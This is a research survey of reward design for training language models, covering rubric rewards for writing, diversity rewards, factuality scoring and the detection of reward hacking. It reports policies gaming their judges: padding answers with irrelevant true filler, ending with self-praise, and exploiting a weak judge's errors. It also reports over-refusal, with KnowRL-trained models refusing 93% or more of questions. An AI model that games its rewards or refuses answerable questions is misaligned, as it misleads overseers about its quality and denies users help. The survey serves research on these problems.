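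The researchers scored their models on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests, at each stage of training, using the benchmark's own 7-billion-parameter critic. The table gives the scores for the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model.

| Version | All requests | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuned without rubrics | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuned with rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
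| Fine-tuned with rubrics, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

Reinforcement learning contributed about a quarter of the overall gain and about a third of the gain in literature and art. The quality of the rubrics mattered more. When the researchers generated each rubric in a single step, the fine-tuned model scored 0.719, slightly less than without rubrics, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.766.

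Four human experts also scored the replies without knowing which model had written them. After the full training, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.546 to 0.708, and an 8-billion-parameter version's rose from 0.592 to 0.741. The experts used the same criteria as the language-model judges, so their scores confirm that the replies met those criteria better but are weaker evidence that people would enjoy reading the replies. In addition, most of the benchmark covers practical writing in fields such as business, law and education.

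Zhao and colleagues did not measure variety either. A rubric could leave a story's plot open, or it could push every reply towards the same few ideas, particularly when the policy reads the rubric before writing.

### Evidence of sameness

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) measured variety directly. They ran five short prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each on each of four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the 20,000 stories and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

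At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Hamilton and Mimno chose those words because they were common in the stories, which partly explains the high figure. Their comparison with published fiction is more convincing. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels. Very short prompts may also encourage a model's default story, although the researchers report similar behaviour with more complex prompts.

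The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo 3's training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source. They found 78,958 stories in the post-training data, but fewer than 4% contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

The formula for the best policy shows how something so rare could become common. If the reference model wrote lighthouse stories 4% of the time and the judge scored them 0.1 higher than the rest, their share would reach 86% with β at 0.02. But the study doesn't establish that this happened, because it traces words through the training data and does not compare the stories OLMo writes after each stage. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories, but they leave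 the question to future research.

Poems show similar repetition. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models each write a prompt for every combination, so that the results would not depend on one prompt's wording. They gave every prompt to 16 open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which wrote about 1.1 million poems.

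The researchers measured the overlap between two poems by dividing the number of content words they share by the number that appear in either. For poems of the same form on the same topic, average overlap ranged from 0.08 for couplets to 0.16 for haiku. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of each model's rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of its rhymes. In a collection of 1,442 published poems the figure was 12%, but the comparison is rough because that collection is much smaller and covers forms and topics unevenly.

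The models were capable of more variety than they usually showed. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words. This is consistent with the formula, under which less favoured answers become rare but never disappear.

Matthews and Hamilton tested only finished models, so they cannot separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of pre-training or supervised fine-tuning. Kirk and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2024. According to Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity in that experiment, but diversity fell notably after the reinforcement learning from human feedback that followed.

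### Multiplying quality by diversity

A developer can also compare the replies within a GRPO group and reward the ones that differ. One simple rule is:

reward = quality × diversity

Here a reply's diversity is the share of other replies in its group that differ from it in meaning. Suppose that in a group of ten stories, five are about a lighthouse, three are about a lost dog and two are about a robbery. The judge gives each lighthouse story 0.8 for quality and each of the others 0.7.

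| Kind of story (invented for illustration) | Quality | Diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 0.8 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Lost dog | 0.7 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Bank robbery | 0.7 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.62 |

Training now makes robbery stories more common, which lowers their diversity score in later groups. If the KL penalty is ignored, the three rewards balance when lighthouse stories make up about 39% of the total and the other two kinds about 30% each. The judge's preference still affects the result but no longer dominates it.

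The rule can also reward a poor story for being odd. A story with a quality of 0.5 that resembles nothing else in the group earns 0.5, more than the better lighthouse stories do.

Albalak and colleagues tested two methods of this type on Qwen3-8B. DARLING, which other researchers developed, uses a trained classifier to decide which replies have the same meaning, as in the example. Diversified GRPO measures the distance between replies' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Albalak and colleagues also trained a version of each with an extra reward for novelty, which is the distance from the original model's replies.

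They then generated 64 replies to each of 100 open-ended prompts from the NoveltyBench benchmark, and a language model scored quality out of 100. The last column of the table shows how many replies differ from one another in meaning and also pass thresholds for quality and novelty. The original model has no figure in that column because its own replies are the baseline for measuring novelty.

| Training | Quality | Different replies | Different, good and novel |
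|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 18.1 | – |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| DARLING with novelty reward | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Diversified GRPO | 87.5 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| Diversified GRPO with novelty reward | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |

Diversified GRPO doubled the number of different replies but lowered quality by three points. Adding the novelty reward to it lowered quality by another ten points and reduced the number of different replies. On its own, DARLING improved quality but barely increased variety, and it did much better with the novelty reward.

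Some of the novelty was superficial. When a prompt asked what a time traveller notices first on arriving in a new era, Diversified GRPO replied with a single terse line and DARLING with a long analysis containing bullet points and invented statistics. The researchers found the same habits across the other prompts. Increasing the number of replies that Diversified GRPO compared for each prompt from 8 to 64, with the novelty reward in place, did not solve the problem. Quality fell to 69.1 and the number of different replies to 24.5. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, who ran Diversified GRPO and DARLING themselves.

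### Setting a minimum standard first

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) rewards variety only after a story meets a minimum standard. A judge checks whether the story follows the prompt, reaches an ending and contains no comments about the writing itself. A story that passes at least two of the three checks can earn up to 1 extra point for diversity of genre, style, tone and names. A badly malformed story gets −1.

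The judge assigns each story one of nine genres, three styles and three tones, and the reward is highest when the stories in a group are spread evenly across each set of categories. For example, the best split of ten stories among humorous, sombre and neutral tones is four in one tone and three in each of the others. The reward for a name is lower if other stories in the group use it, which should discourage the model from repeating names such as Elias.

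Before this training, the researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 18 million tokens of creative writing, which weakened its ability to follow instructions. To restore it, they subtracted the base version's weights from those of Meta's instruction-following version and added 60% of the difference to the new model's weights. The final method, DivLM, combines this preparation with GRPO.

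| Version | Basic quality | Diversity reward | Distance between stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-following model | 0.922 | 0.378 | 0.125 |
| GRPO only | 0.994 | 0.447 | 0.167 |
| Creative writing data only | 0.742 | 0.570 | 0.174 |
| DivLM (both) | 0.990 | 0.705 | 0.226 |

Human-written stories for the same prompts had an average distance of 0.297, so DivLM closed more than half of the gap. Sets of ten DivLM stories covered an average of 3.4 of the nine genres, up from 1.9. The share of stories that followed the prompt fell slightly, from 99.7% to 98.1%. The basic quality score depends on whether a story is coherent, complete and on topic, so a dull story can still score 0.99.

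As a better check, three people rated each set of five stories, for 30 prompts and three methods. DivLM averaged 4.0 out of 5 for quality and 3.9 for diversity. Diversity Quality Optimization matched its quality but scored only 2.8 for diversity, and Diversified DPO scored 1.8 for quality and 3.0 for diversity. The raters did not assess Meta's original model, so these results don't show whether DivLM's stories are better or worse than the original model's.

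GRPO alone increased diversity much less than the full method did. Reinforcement learning can reward a rare kind of story only if the policy sometimes writes it, and the creative writing data apparently widened the range of stories the policy wrote. The researchers also found that restoring more of Meta's instruction training made the stories more complete but less varied. This is direct evidence that the stages after pre-training narrow a model's writing, although those stages include more than reinforcement learning.

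The choice of diversity measure also matters. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded only the distance between embeddings, that distance rose to 0.230, but the stories became more alike in tone and style. The diversity score for tone fell from 0.532 before reinforcement learning to 0.360 after it, and the score for style fell from 0.546 to 0.237. Dividing stories evenly among fixed categories can conflict with what the user asked for, since some users who request a sad story about a dead cat would get a comedy.

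### Training a model to suggest directions

Albalak and colleagues argue that rewarding creative stories directly is self-defeating, because rewarding a novel story makes the model more likely to write it again, and repetition makes it less novel. Their alternative, creative priming, leaves the writing model unchanged. They train a second model to read the user's prompt and write a short suggestion, called a primer, for the writing model to follow.

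For the time-traveller prompt, the original model described an iridescent sky and floating platforms. When one primer suggested focusing on a single object that should not exist in that era, the same model described a carved obsidian tablet with faintly pulsing strands of metal in its cracks.

During training, the second model writes eight primers for each prompt, and the writer produces eight replies from each primer. Each primer's reward is the product of several scores, which cover the quality and novelty of the replies, their variety within one primer and across primers, a judge's opinion of the primer, and how much the primers differ from each other. GRPO then updates only the model that writes primers.

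With Qwen3-8B as the writer, creative priming produced 22.8 different, good and novel replies out of 64, compared with 16.4 for the best method that trains the writer directly. Quality fell from 90.5 to 85.7. Without the novelty reward, creative priming produced 16.1 such replies, with a quality of 88.2.

An untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote primers produced only 4.5, so training clearly helped. However, the models trained with DARLING and Diversified GRPO also wrote better primers than the untrained model, despite having no training in that task. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from giving the writer more varied instructions, whether or not the second model has learned general principles of creativity, as the researchers believe it has.

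The primers also worked with writers that were not part of the second model's training. They raised the number of different replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2.8 to 28.5 out of 64, and its quality score from 90.2 to 94.3. Across four commercial models, the number of different replies increased by a factor of 4.5 to 10, and quality stayed the same or improved. A language model assigned the quality scores using criteria that included surprise, so the scores partly measure novelty.

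Creative priming adds a generation step to every reply and cannot give the model skills it lacks. With Qwen3-8B, it also slightly lowers the average rating of replies. It mainly benefits people who ask for a story several times or compare their stories with someone else's.

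## Rewarding factual accuracy

Invention is welcome in a short story, but not in an answer about which plants are poisonous to cats. Accuracy looks like one of the easier qualities to reward, because a judge can compare facts with documents, which it cannot do with wit or warmth. Since a long answer usually mixes true and false statements, the developer still has to decide how heavily to penalize a false one, and whether saying nothing would have been better.

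### Checking an answer claim by claim

Researchers usually score a long answer in four steps. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. A search system retrieves evidence for each claim, a model decides whether the evidence supports it, and a formula combines the verdicts into one score. For example, "Lilies are poisonous to cats and can cause kidney failure within three days" contains three atomic claims, about toxicity, kidney failure and timing. If the sentence said "three minutes" instead, only the claim about timing would be false.

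FActScore, an early method of this kind from 2023, reports precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, note that its way of extracting claims works only for biographies. VeriScore, from 2024, covers other subjects. It extracts only claims that someone could verify, uses the surrounding sentences to work out what each claim refers to, and checks the claims against web search results. It also measures whether the answer contains enough facts:

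P = S / T, R = min(1, S / K), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

Here S is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and K is the number of claims a full answer should contain, usually the median across many models' answers. P is precision, R is recall, and F1@K is their harmonic mean.

VeriScore counts a claim as an error whether the evidence refutes it or is merely insufficient, so a true claim about an obscure plant fails if the search misses the right page. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) label these two cases separately in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. Two of the researchers in Amatya and colleagues' study labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted, but only 65% of its rejections.

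A refusal to answer contains no claims about the subject, so its precision is zero divided by zero, and every method needs a convention for scoring it. The convention can greatly change a model's score. One model in the same study often gave answers with no checkable claims, and its average precision was 10.1% when these answers counted as zero and 78.1% when they were left out.

### What each scoring rule rewards

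Suppose a user asks which plants are dangerous to cats. The table scores four possible answers under four rules, with K set to 20.

| Answer (invented for illustration) | Precision | True claims | F1@20 | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, all true | 1.00 | 5 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 20 claims, 18 of them true | 0.90 | 18 | 0.90 | 0 |
| The same 20, plus 20 true claims about gardening | 0.95 | 38 | 0.97 | 0 |
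| "I don't know" | 0 by convention | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The five-claim answer has higher precision than the one with 18 true claims. If precision were the reward and a GRPO group contained only these two answers, the short one would have an advantage of +1 and the detailed one −1, so the policy would learn to say less. Li and colleagues report that training with FActScore as the reward consistently increased precision but reduced recall.

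Counting true claims has the opposite effect and favours the answer padded with gardening facts. Padding also raises F1@20, and it raises precision from 0.90 to 0.95 because the added easy facts make the two errors a smaller share of the claims. None of these rules checks whether a claim helps to answer the question.

The all-or-nothing rule gives 1 to an answer without errors and 0 to any other, so the answer with 18 true claims scores the same as one that is wrong throughout. As with a rubric's gate, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. The rule also favours short answers, and a refusal always passes. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with five claims has no errors 77% of the time, but an answer with 20 claims has none only 36% of the time.

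### When to say "I don't know"

Many tests that use short questions with one right answer give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A model with a 10% chance of being right then averages 0.1 points by guessing and gets nothing for answering "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that grading without a penalty for errors rewards guessing.

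If a right answer earns a points, a wrong one loses b and a refusal earns c, answering pays when the chance of being right, p, satisfies:

p > (b + c) / (a + b)

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Refusal | Answering pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Equal penalty for errors | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| Same reward for right answers and refusals | 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |

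KnowRL is a reinforcement learning method for factual questions. The table shows the part of its reward that depends on correctness. A 67% confidence threshold for answering might suit a medical question, but if the policy's confidence rarely reaches that level, it can get a higher reward by refusing every question.

When Amatya and colleagues retrained models with KnowRL, four runs ended with the policy refusing 97% to 100% of the time. These runs either skipped the initial stage of supervised fine-tuning or used the learning rate in the released code, which was ten times the one in the KnowRL paper. With the initial stage and the paper's learning rate, the refusal rate stayed near 0.2%.

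The released KnowRL model also refuses very often. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it refused 93.0%, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. Right answers fell from nine to two, but reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because that measure leaves out refusals, and the KnowRL model attempted only 35 questions.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

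In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, designed a reward to prevent both short answers and padded ones. They had found that reasoning models were less accurate in long answers than similar models without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1's precision averaged 44.7% over six sets of questions, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

In early experiments with a factuality reward, one model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward therefore has a term for relevance:

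reward = S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · better

The first term is close to precision. The second rewards detail, but each extra true claim adds less than the one before. In the third, "better" is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one that the original model wrote, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero, but it also favors longer answers. The answer with five true claims about plants now scores 5/6, or 0.83, and the one with 18 true claims out of 20 scores 18/21, or 0.86, which reverses their order.

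Whether padding raises an answer's score depends on the weights λ and μ. Suppose the comparison model prefers the 20-claim answer to the original model's answer, but does not prefer the version padded with gardening facts to the original model's answer. With λ at 0.01 and μ at 0.1, the 20-claim answer scores 0.99 and the padded one scores 0.96. If λ is raised to 0.1 and μ stays the same, the padded answer scores higher, at 1.29 compared with 1.25.

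The Meta group first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 of the model's own most accurate answers, then trained it with Dr. GRPO on about 4,000 prompts. The table averages the results over the six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | True claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
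| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision but the worst answers, because the model added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Rewarding relevance along with precision lowered precision by less than two points and raised the win rate above 50%. When the weight on detail rose to 0.1, the win rate fell again, as we would expect from the plant example. Rewarding precision alone did not make the model say less here, probably because of the 1 added to T.

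For their main model, the researchers chose to reward precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail. DPO achieved almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

These are large gains, but no person checked the answers. VeriScore was used for both the reward and the test score, although different models ran the checks for each. The win rate is the more independent measure because GPT-4o was not used in the training.

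### The cost of checking

The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer because it worked through sentences and claims largely one after another. Chen and colleagues at Meta ran these steps in parallel and reduced the time to less than five seconds. Checking 16,000 answers (four for each of 4,000 prompts) one at a time would take about 533 hours at the original speed and at most 22 hours at the new one. The checking models still occupied 32 GPUs, compared with 40 for training the policy and generating its answers. Human checkers would cost about $64,000 for the same 16,000 answers, at an estimated $4 each.

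Li and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, prepare a checklist of facts for each question before training, so that they don't have to search during it. They sample eight answers to the question from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the supported ones. During training, a model compares each new answer with the checklist. If the list has 20 facts and the answer states 12 correctly, contradicts 2 and omits 6, its recall is 12/20, or 0.60, and its precision is 12/14, or 0.86. A small model trained on the verified claims also estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true.

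Gardening facts would not improve the recall score, because they are not on the list. However, the list contains only facts that appeared at least once in the original model's eight attempts, so no other facts count towards recall.

### Rewarding only answers without errors

A faster way to check an answer is to read it once and look for mistakes. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) do this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* with Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). They collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training prompt. During training, Qwen3-32B reads the whole answer alongside the most relevant passages and scores it 0 if it contradicts them anywhere and 1 otherwise. This method checks two to four times as many answers in a given time as extracting and checking separate claims.

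Because the judge checks only for contradictions, Binary RAR doesn't penalize a true claim that the search failed to confirm or an invented one that no retrieved page mentions.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards: a general judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10, VeriScore, and Binary RAR. In the table, the long-answer column gives the share of claims that the evidence did not support, and the short-answer column gives the share of questions that the model got wrong. Both are averages over two tests. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge how well answers follow general instructions.

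| Reward | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training with the general judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's score by only 0.1 points because the judge gave more weight to detailed coverage. Developers who rely on a judge without evidence could therefore be training their chatbots to hallucinate more.

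On biographies, training with Binary RAR cut the policy's claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy mostly left out wrong claims, even though an all-or-nothing reward could have taught it to say almost nothing.

Binary RAR gives 1 point for a right short answer and 1 for "I don't know", so the reward by itself never favours answering. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the trained model refused 55.2% of the time. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 18 right and 27 wrong, compared with 20 right and 71 wrong before training, so the added refusals mostly replaced wrong answers. When the model was told always to answer, its accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as the 20.2% before training, so training had not removed knowledge. The paper's abstract reports 44.4% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA, but this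 is the drop in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 62%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the model's restraint to the KL penalty, which discourages changing answers that already earn the reward. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001, one experiment produced short, uninformative answers that avoided errors. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. But even at 0.003, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of an error-free answer by e to the power of 333, so training has to stop long before it reaches that point. The researchers ended a run when a saved version of the model lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability.

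That rule makes the comparison with VeriScore harder to interpret. The model trained on VeriScore lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the rule either did not apply to it or took effect too late. The description of the VeriScore reward also mentions only extracting and checking claims, not the relevance term, and the Meta group's results without that term showed a similar loss of quality. Binary RAR may therefore have beaten a weaker version of the VeriScore reward.

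The quality of the model's answers still fell when the researchers made the VeriScore reward all-or-nothing, giving 1 point to answers with a precision of at least 0.5 and 0 to the rest. Asking the Binary RAR judge for a rating from 0 to 10 worked worse than asking for a binary one, because the policy learned which styles the judge preferred. The researchers conclude that the judge has to read the answer as a whole and give a simple verdict.

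### Choosing which thoughts to include

A reasoning model can consider a doubtful fact without including it in its answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) train models to do this with a method they call calibration-aware generation. The model labels the reliability of each reasoning step after writing it, then bases its answer on the steps it marked as reliable.

To create the training examples, the researchers let a model reason and answer as usual, then used VeriScore to measure the share of supported claims in each step. They labeled steps above a threshold "reliable" and the rest "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to remove or weaken anything that depended on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 5,000 such examples.

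The best threshold for including a claim depends on how bad an error is. If a true claim adds u₁ to the answer's value and a false one subtracts u₂, the model should include a claim when its chance of being true is at least u₂ / (u₁ + u₂). If the penalty for a false claim is three times the value of a true one, the threshold is 75%. This applies the earlier rule for short answers, where a refusal scores zero, to each claim in a long answer.

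The method uses supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward, but Luo and colleagues also trained the same models with VeriScore and Binary RAR as rewards. The table shows the average F1 score over five sets of questions, which reflects both precision and the number of supported facts. For the two smaller models, the researchers added a second stage, distillation, in which a larger trained model guided the smaller model's own answers token by token.

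| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Reliability labels | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Reliability labels and distillation | 66.1 | 70.6 | – | – |

Both the labels and the rewritten answers mattered. For Qwen3-14B, training on the labels with the original answers gave an average of 68.0, hardly better than no training. Training on the rewritten answers without the labels gave 69.7. The full method also made the Qwen models' answers 56% to 63% shorter. Supported claims beyond K don't raise F1, so a model can drop many facts from its longest answers without lowering its score.

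The results for Binary RAR are hard to reconcile with those of its developers, who reported a large reduction in errors for Qwen3-8B with almost no loss of correct claims in biographies. That should have raised the model's F1 score on biographies considerably, but in this test the score went from 39.9 to 40.1. The developers of a competing method ran the test with a different judge and possibly different training settings, so it does not refute the original result, but it suggests that the benefit depends on details of the setup.

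### Five methods under equal conditions

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent comparison of training methods for factual accuracy. It included KnowRL and the Meta group's method, but not Binary RAR or calibration-aware generation. The other three methods were FLAME and FactAlign, which learn from answers scored in advance, and FAITH, which estimates whether the model knows an answer and uses PPO to reward it for responding accordingly.

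They first tried to repeat each method's own experiments.

| Method | Published result | Result when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 5.6 points more accurate on biographies than standard training, and as helpful | 2.6 points more accurate, but preferred in only 37.7% of comparisons |
| FactAlign | Higher F1 score | Released model gained 2.7 points; retrained model lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Higher accuracy on SimpleQA | Released model's score rose, but it refused 93% of questions |
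| Meta group's method | About 20 points more precise | 1 to 3 points more precise after a tenth of the training |
| FAITH, without its final correction stage | 1.2 points more precise | 0.3 points more precise; almost never refused |

None of the methods reproduced in full. FLAME's gain in accuracy and the released FactAlign model held up best. Retraining FactAlign without a set of general preference data produced no gain, and FactAlign had also reported no gain without that data.

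The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with all five methods and tested every version the same way, using VeriScore to check nearly 500 biographies and about 250 answers to factual instructions. They also had a language model remove what they call filler (claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt) from the count of supported claims. The table gives precision before and after this filtering.

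| Training | Biographies | Filtered | Instructions | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| Meta group's method | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Filtering moved the original model from second to fifth out of six in precision on biographies, and moved the model trained with the Meta group's method from fourth to second. On instructions, filtering moved the latter model from first to a tie for fourth. Most of the score differences are too small to be statistically reliable, so these changes in rank are better evidence about the test than about the methods.

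FAITH's lead on biographies is an artefact of their length. Its training examples had very short answers, and its biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3, so they contained almost no false claims. The only other significant improvement was the Meta method's 1.7-point gain over the original model in filtered F1 score on biographies. This gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23.

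About two fifths of the long biographies contained filler. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with the Meta method without its relevance term said that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term. The relevance term can add at most 0.1, so it can do little to discourage such answers. In a second run that included the relevance term, rewards still rose with the amount of filler.

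Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. The reward certainly makes it possible, but the results are weaker evidence that the model learned to do it. On biographies, filtering reduced the original Llama model's precision by 6.8 points and that of the model trained with the Meta method by only 4.1. On instructions, the original model lost 12.7 points and the trained model lost 15.3. Llama evidently wrote a lot of filler before this training. The filter also exaggerates the problem, because the two human checkers agreed with only 55% of its removals.

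The trained models did no better on short questions. The Meta method lowered the share of correct answers on TruthfulQA from 41.6% to 23.1%, and FAITH lowered it to 17.0%. Few of the Meta-trained model's short answers used the format its reward required, so what it had learned for long answers did not carry over well. FLAME's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but it attempted fewer questions and got no more right overall.

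The comparison treats the methods equally, but its training conditions put all of them at a disadvantage. The researchers trained each model once, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and often trained for less time than the original developers. The Meta method ran for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and its reward barely changed. This shows that a short run achieves little, but doesn't test whether the full training would produce the published gains. In the methods that began with supervised fine-tuning, the later stage changed precision by less than three points.

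The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. FLAME and the Meta method, which had scored below the original model, now scored above it, and the Meta method's lead was statistically significant. Even with the same evidence, two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers.

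## Detecting and limiting reward hacking during training

A policy can raise its factuality score by adding filler claims that don't make an answer more useful, and it can exploit a reward for any other quality in a similar way. The training score rises both when the policy writes better answers and when it exploits a flaw in the judge or the rubric. To distinguish the two, a developer needs a second measurement that training does not optimise.

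### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + judge bias + noise

Noise is random error, and bias is credit that the judge consistently gives for features that don't make an answer better. Judges commonly favour length, flattery, and claims about the answer's own quality, such as a statement that it meets every requirement. Some also favour particular words or layouts.

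GRPO uses only each reply's total reward. If correcting a mistake raises the reward by 0.1, and ending with a sentence that praises the reply also raises it by 0.1 because the judge is biased, training reinforces both changes equally. The praise is easier to learn because the policy can add it to every reply, whereas each mistake needs its own correction. Once the policy has made all the corrections it can, bias accounts for more of the remaining differences in reward between replies.

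| Stage of training (invented for illustration) | Average quality | Average bias | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| End | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

A developer who saw only the last column would keep the final version, although the middle version was better. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a period in which average bias rises while average quality stays level or falls. In this example, that happens only in the second half of training.

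This pattern predates rubric rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) described it for learned reward models. According to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), that paper showed that a "gold" score, which stands in for true quality, rises and then falls as training continues.

### Weak and strong judges

In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI published a detailed study of the same problem with rubrics, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and, separately, on science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B.

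A panel of three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the policy's answers against the same rubrics, but its marks did not affect training. In a test before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields. The panel can be wrong too, but its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar tests.

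Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. For example, if the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects six, the share is 60%.

| Training judge | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medicine | Science |
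|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Most of the policy's apparent gains late in training with the weak judge were therefore not real by the panel's standard. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, so a larger policy did not solve the problem. The figures are also conservative, because all three panel models had to reject a criterion for it to count as rejected.

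However, the measure counts a borderline criterion as new each time the judge's verdict flips back to crediting it. As real progress slows, these flips could make up a larger share of the new credits even if the policy isn't learning to exploit anything.

On HealthBench, which provides a separate check, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316. This supports the view that the first policy got worse while the weak judge's scores for it rose.

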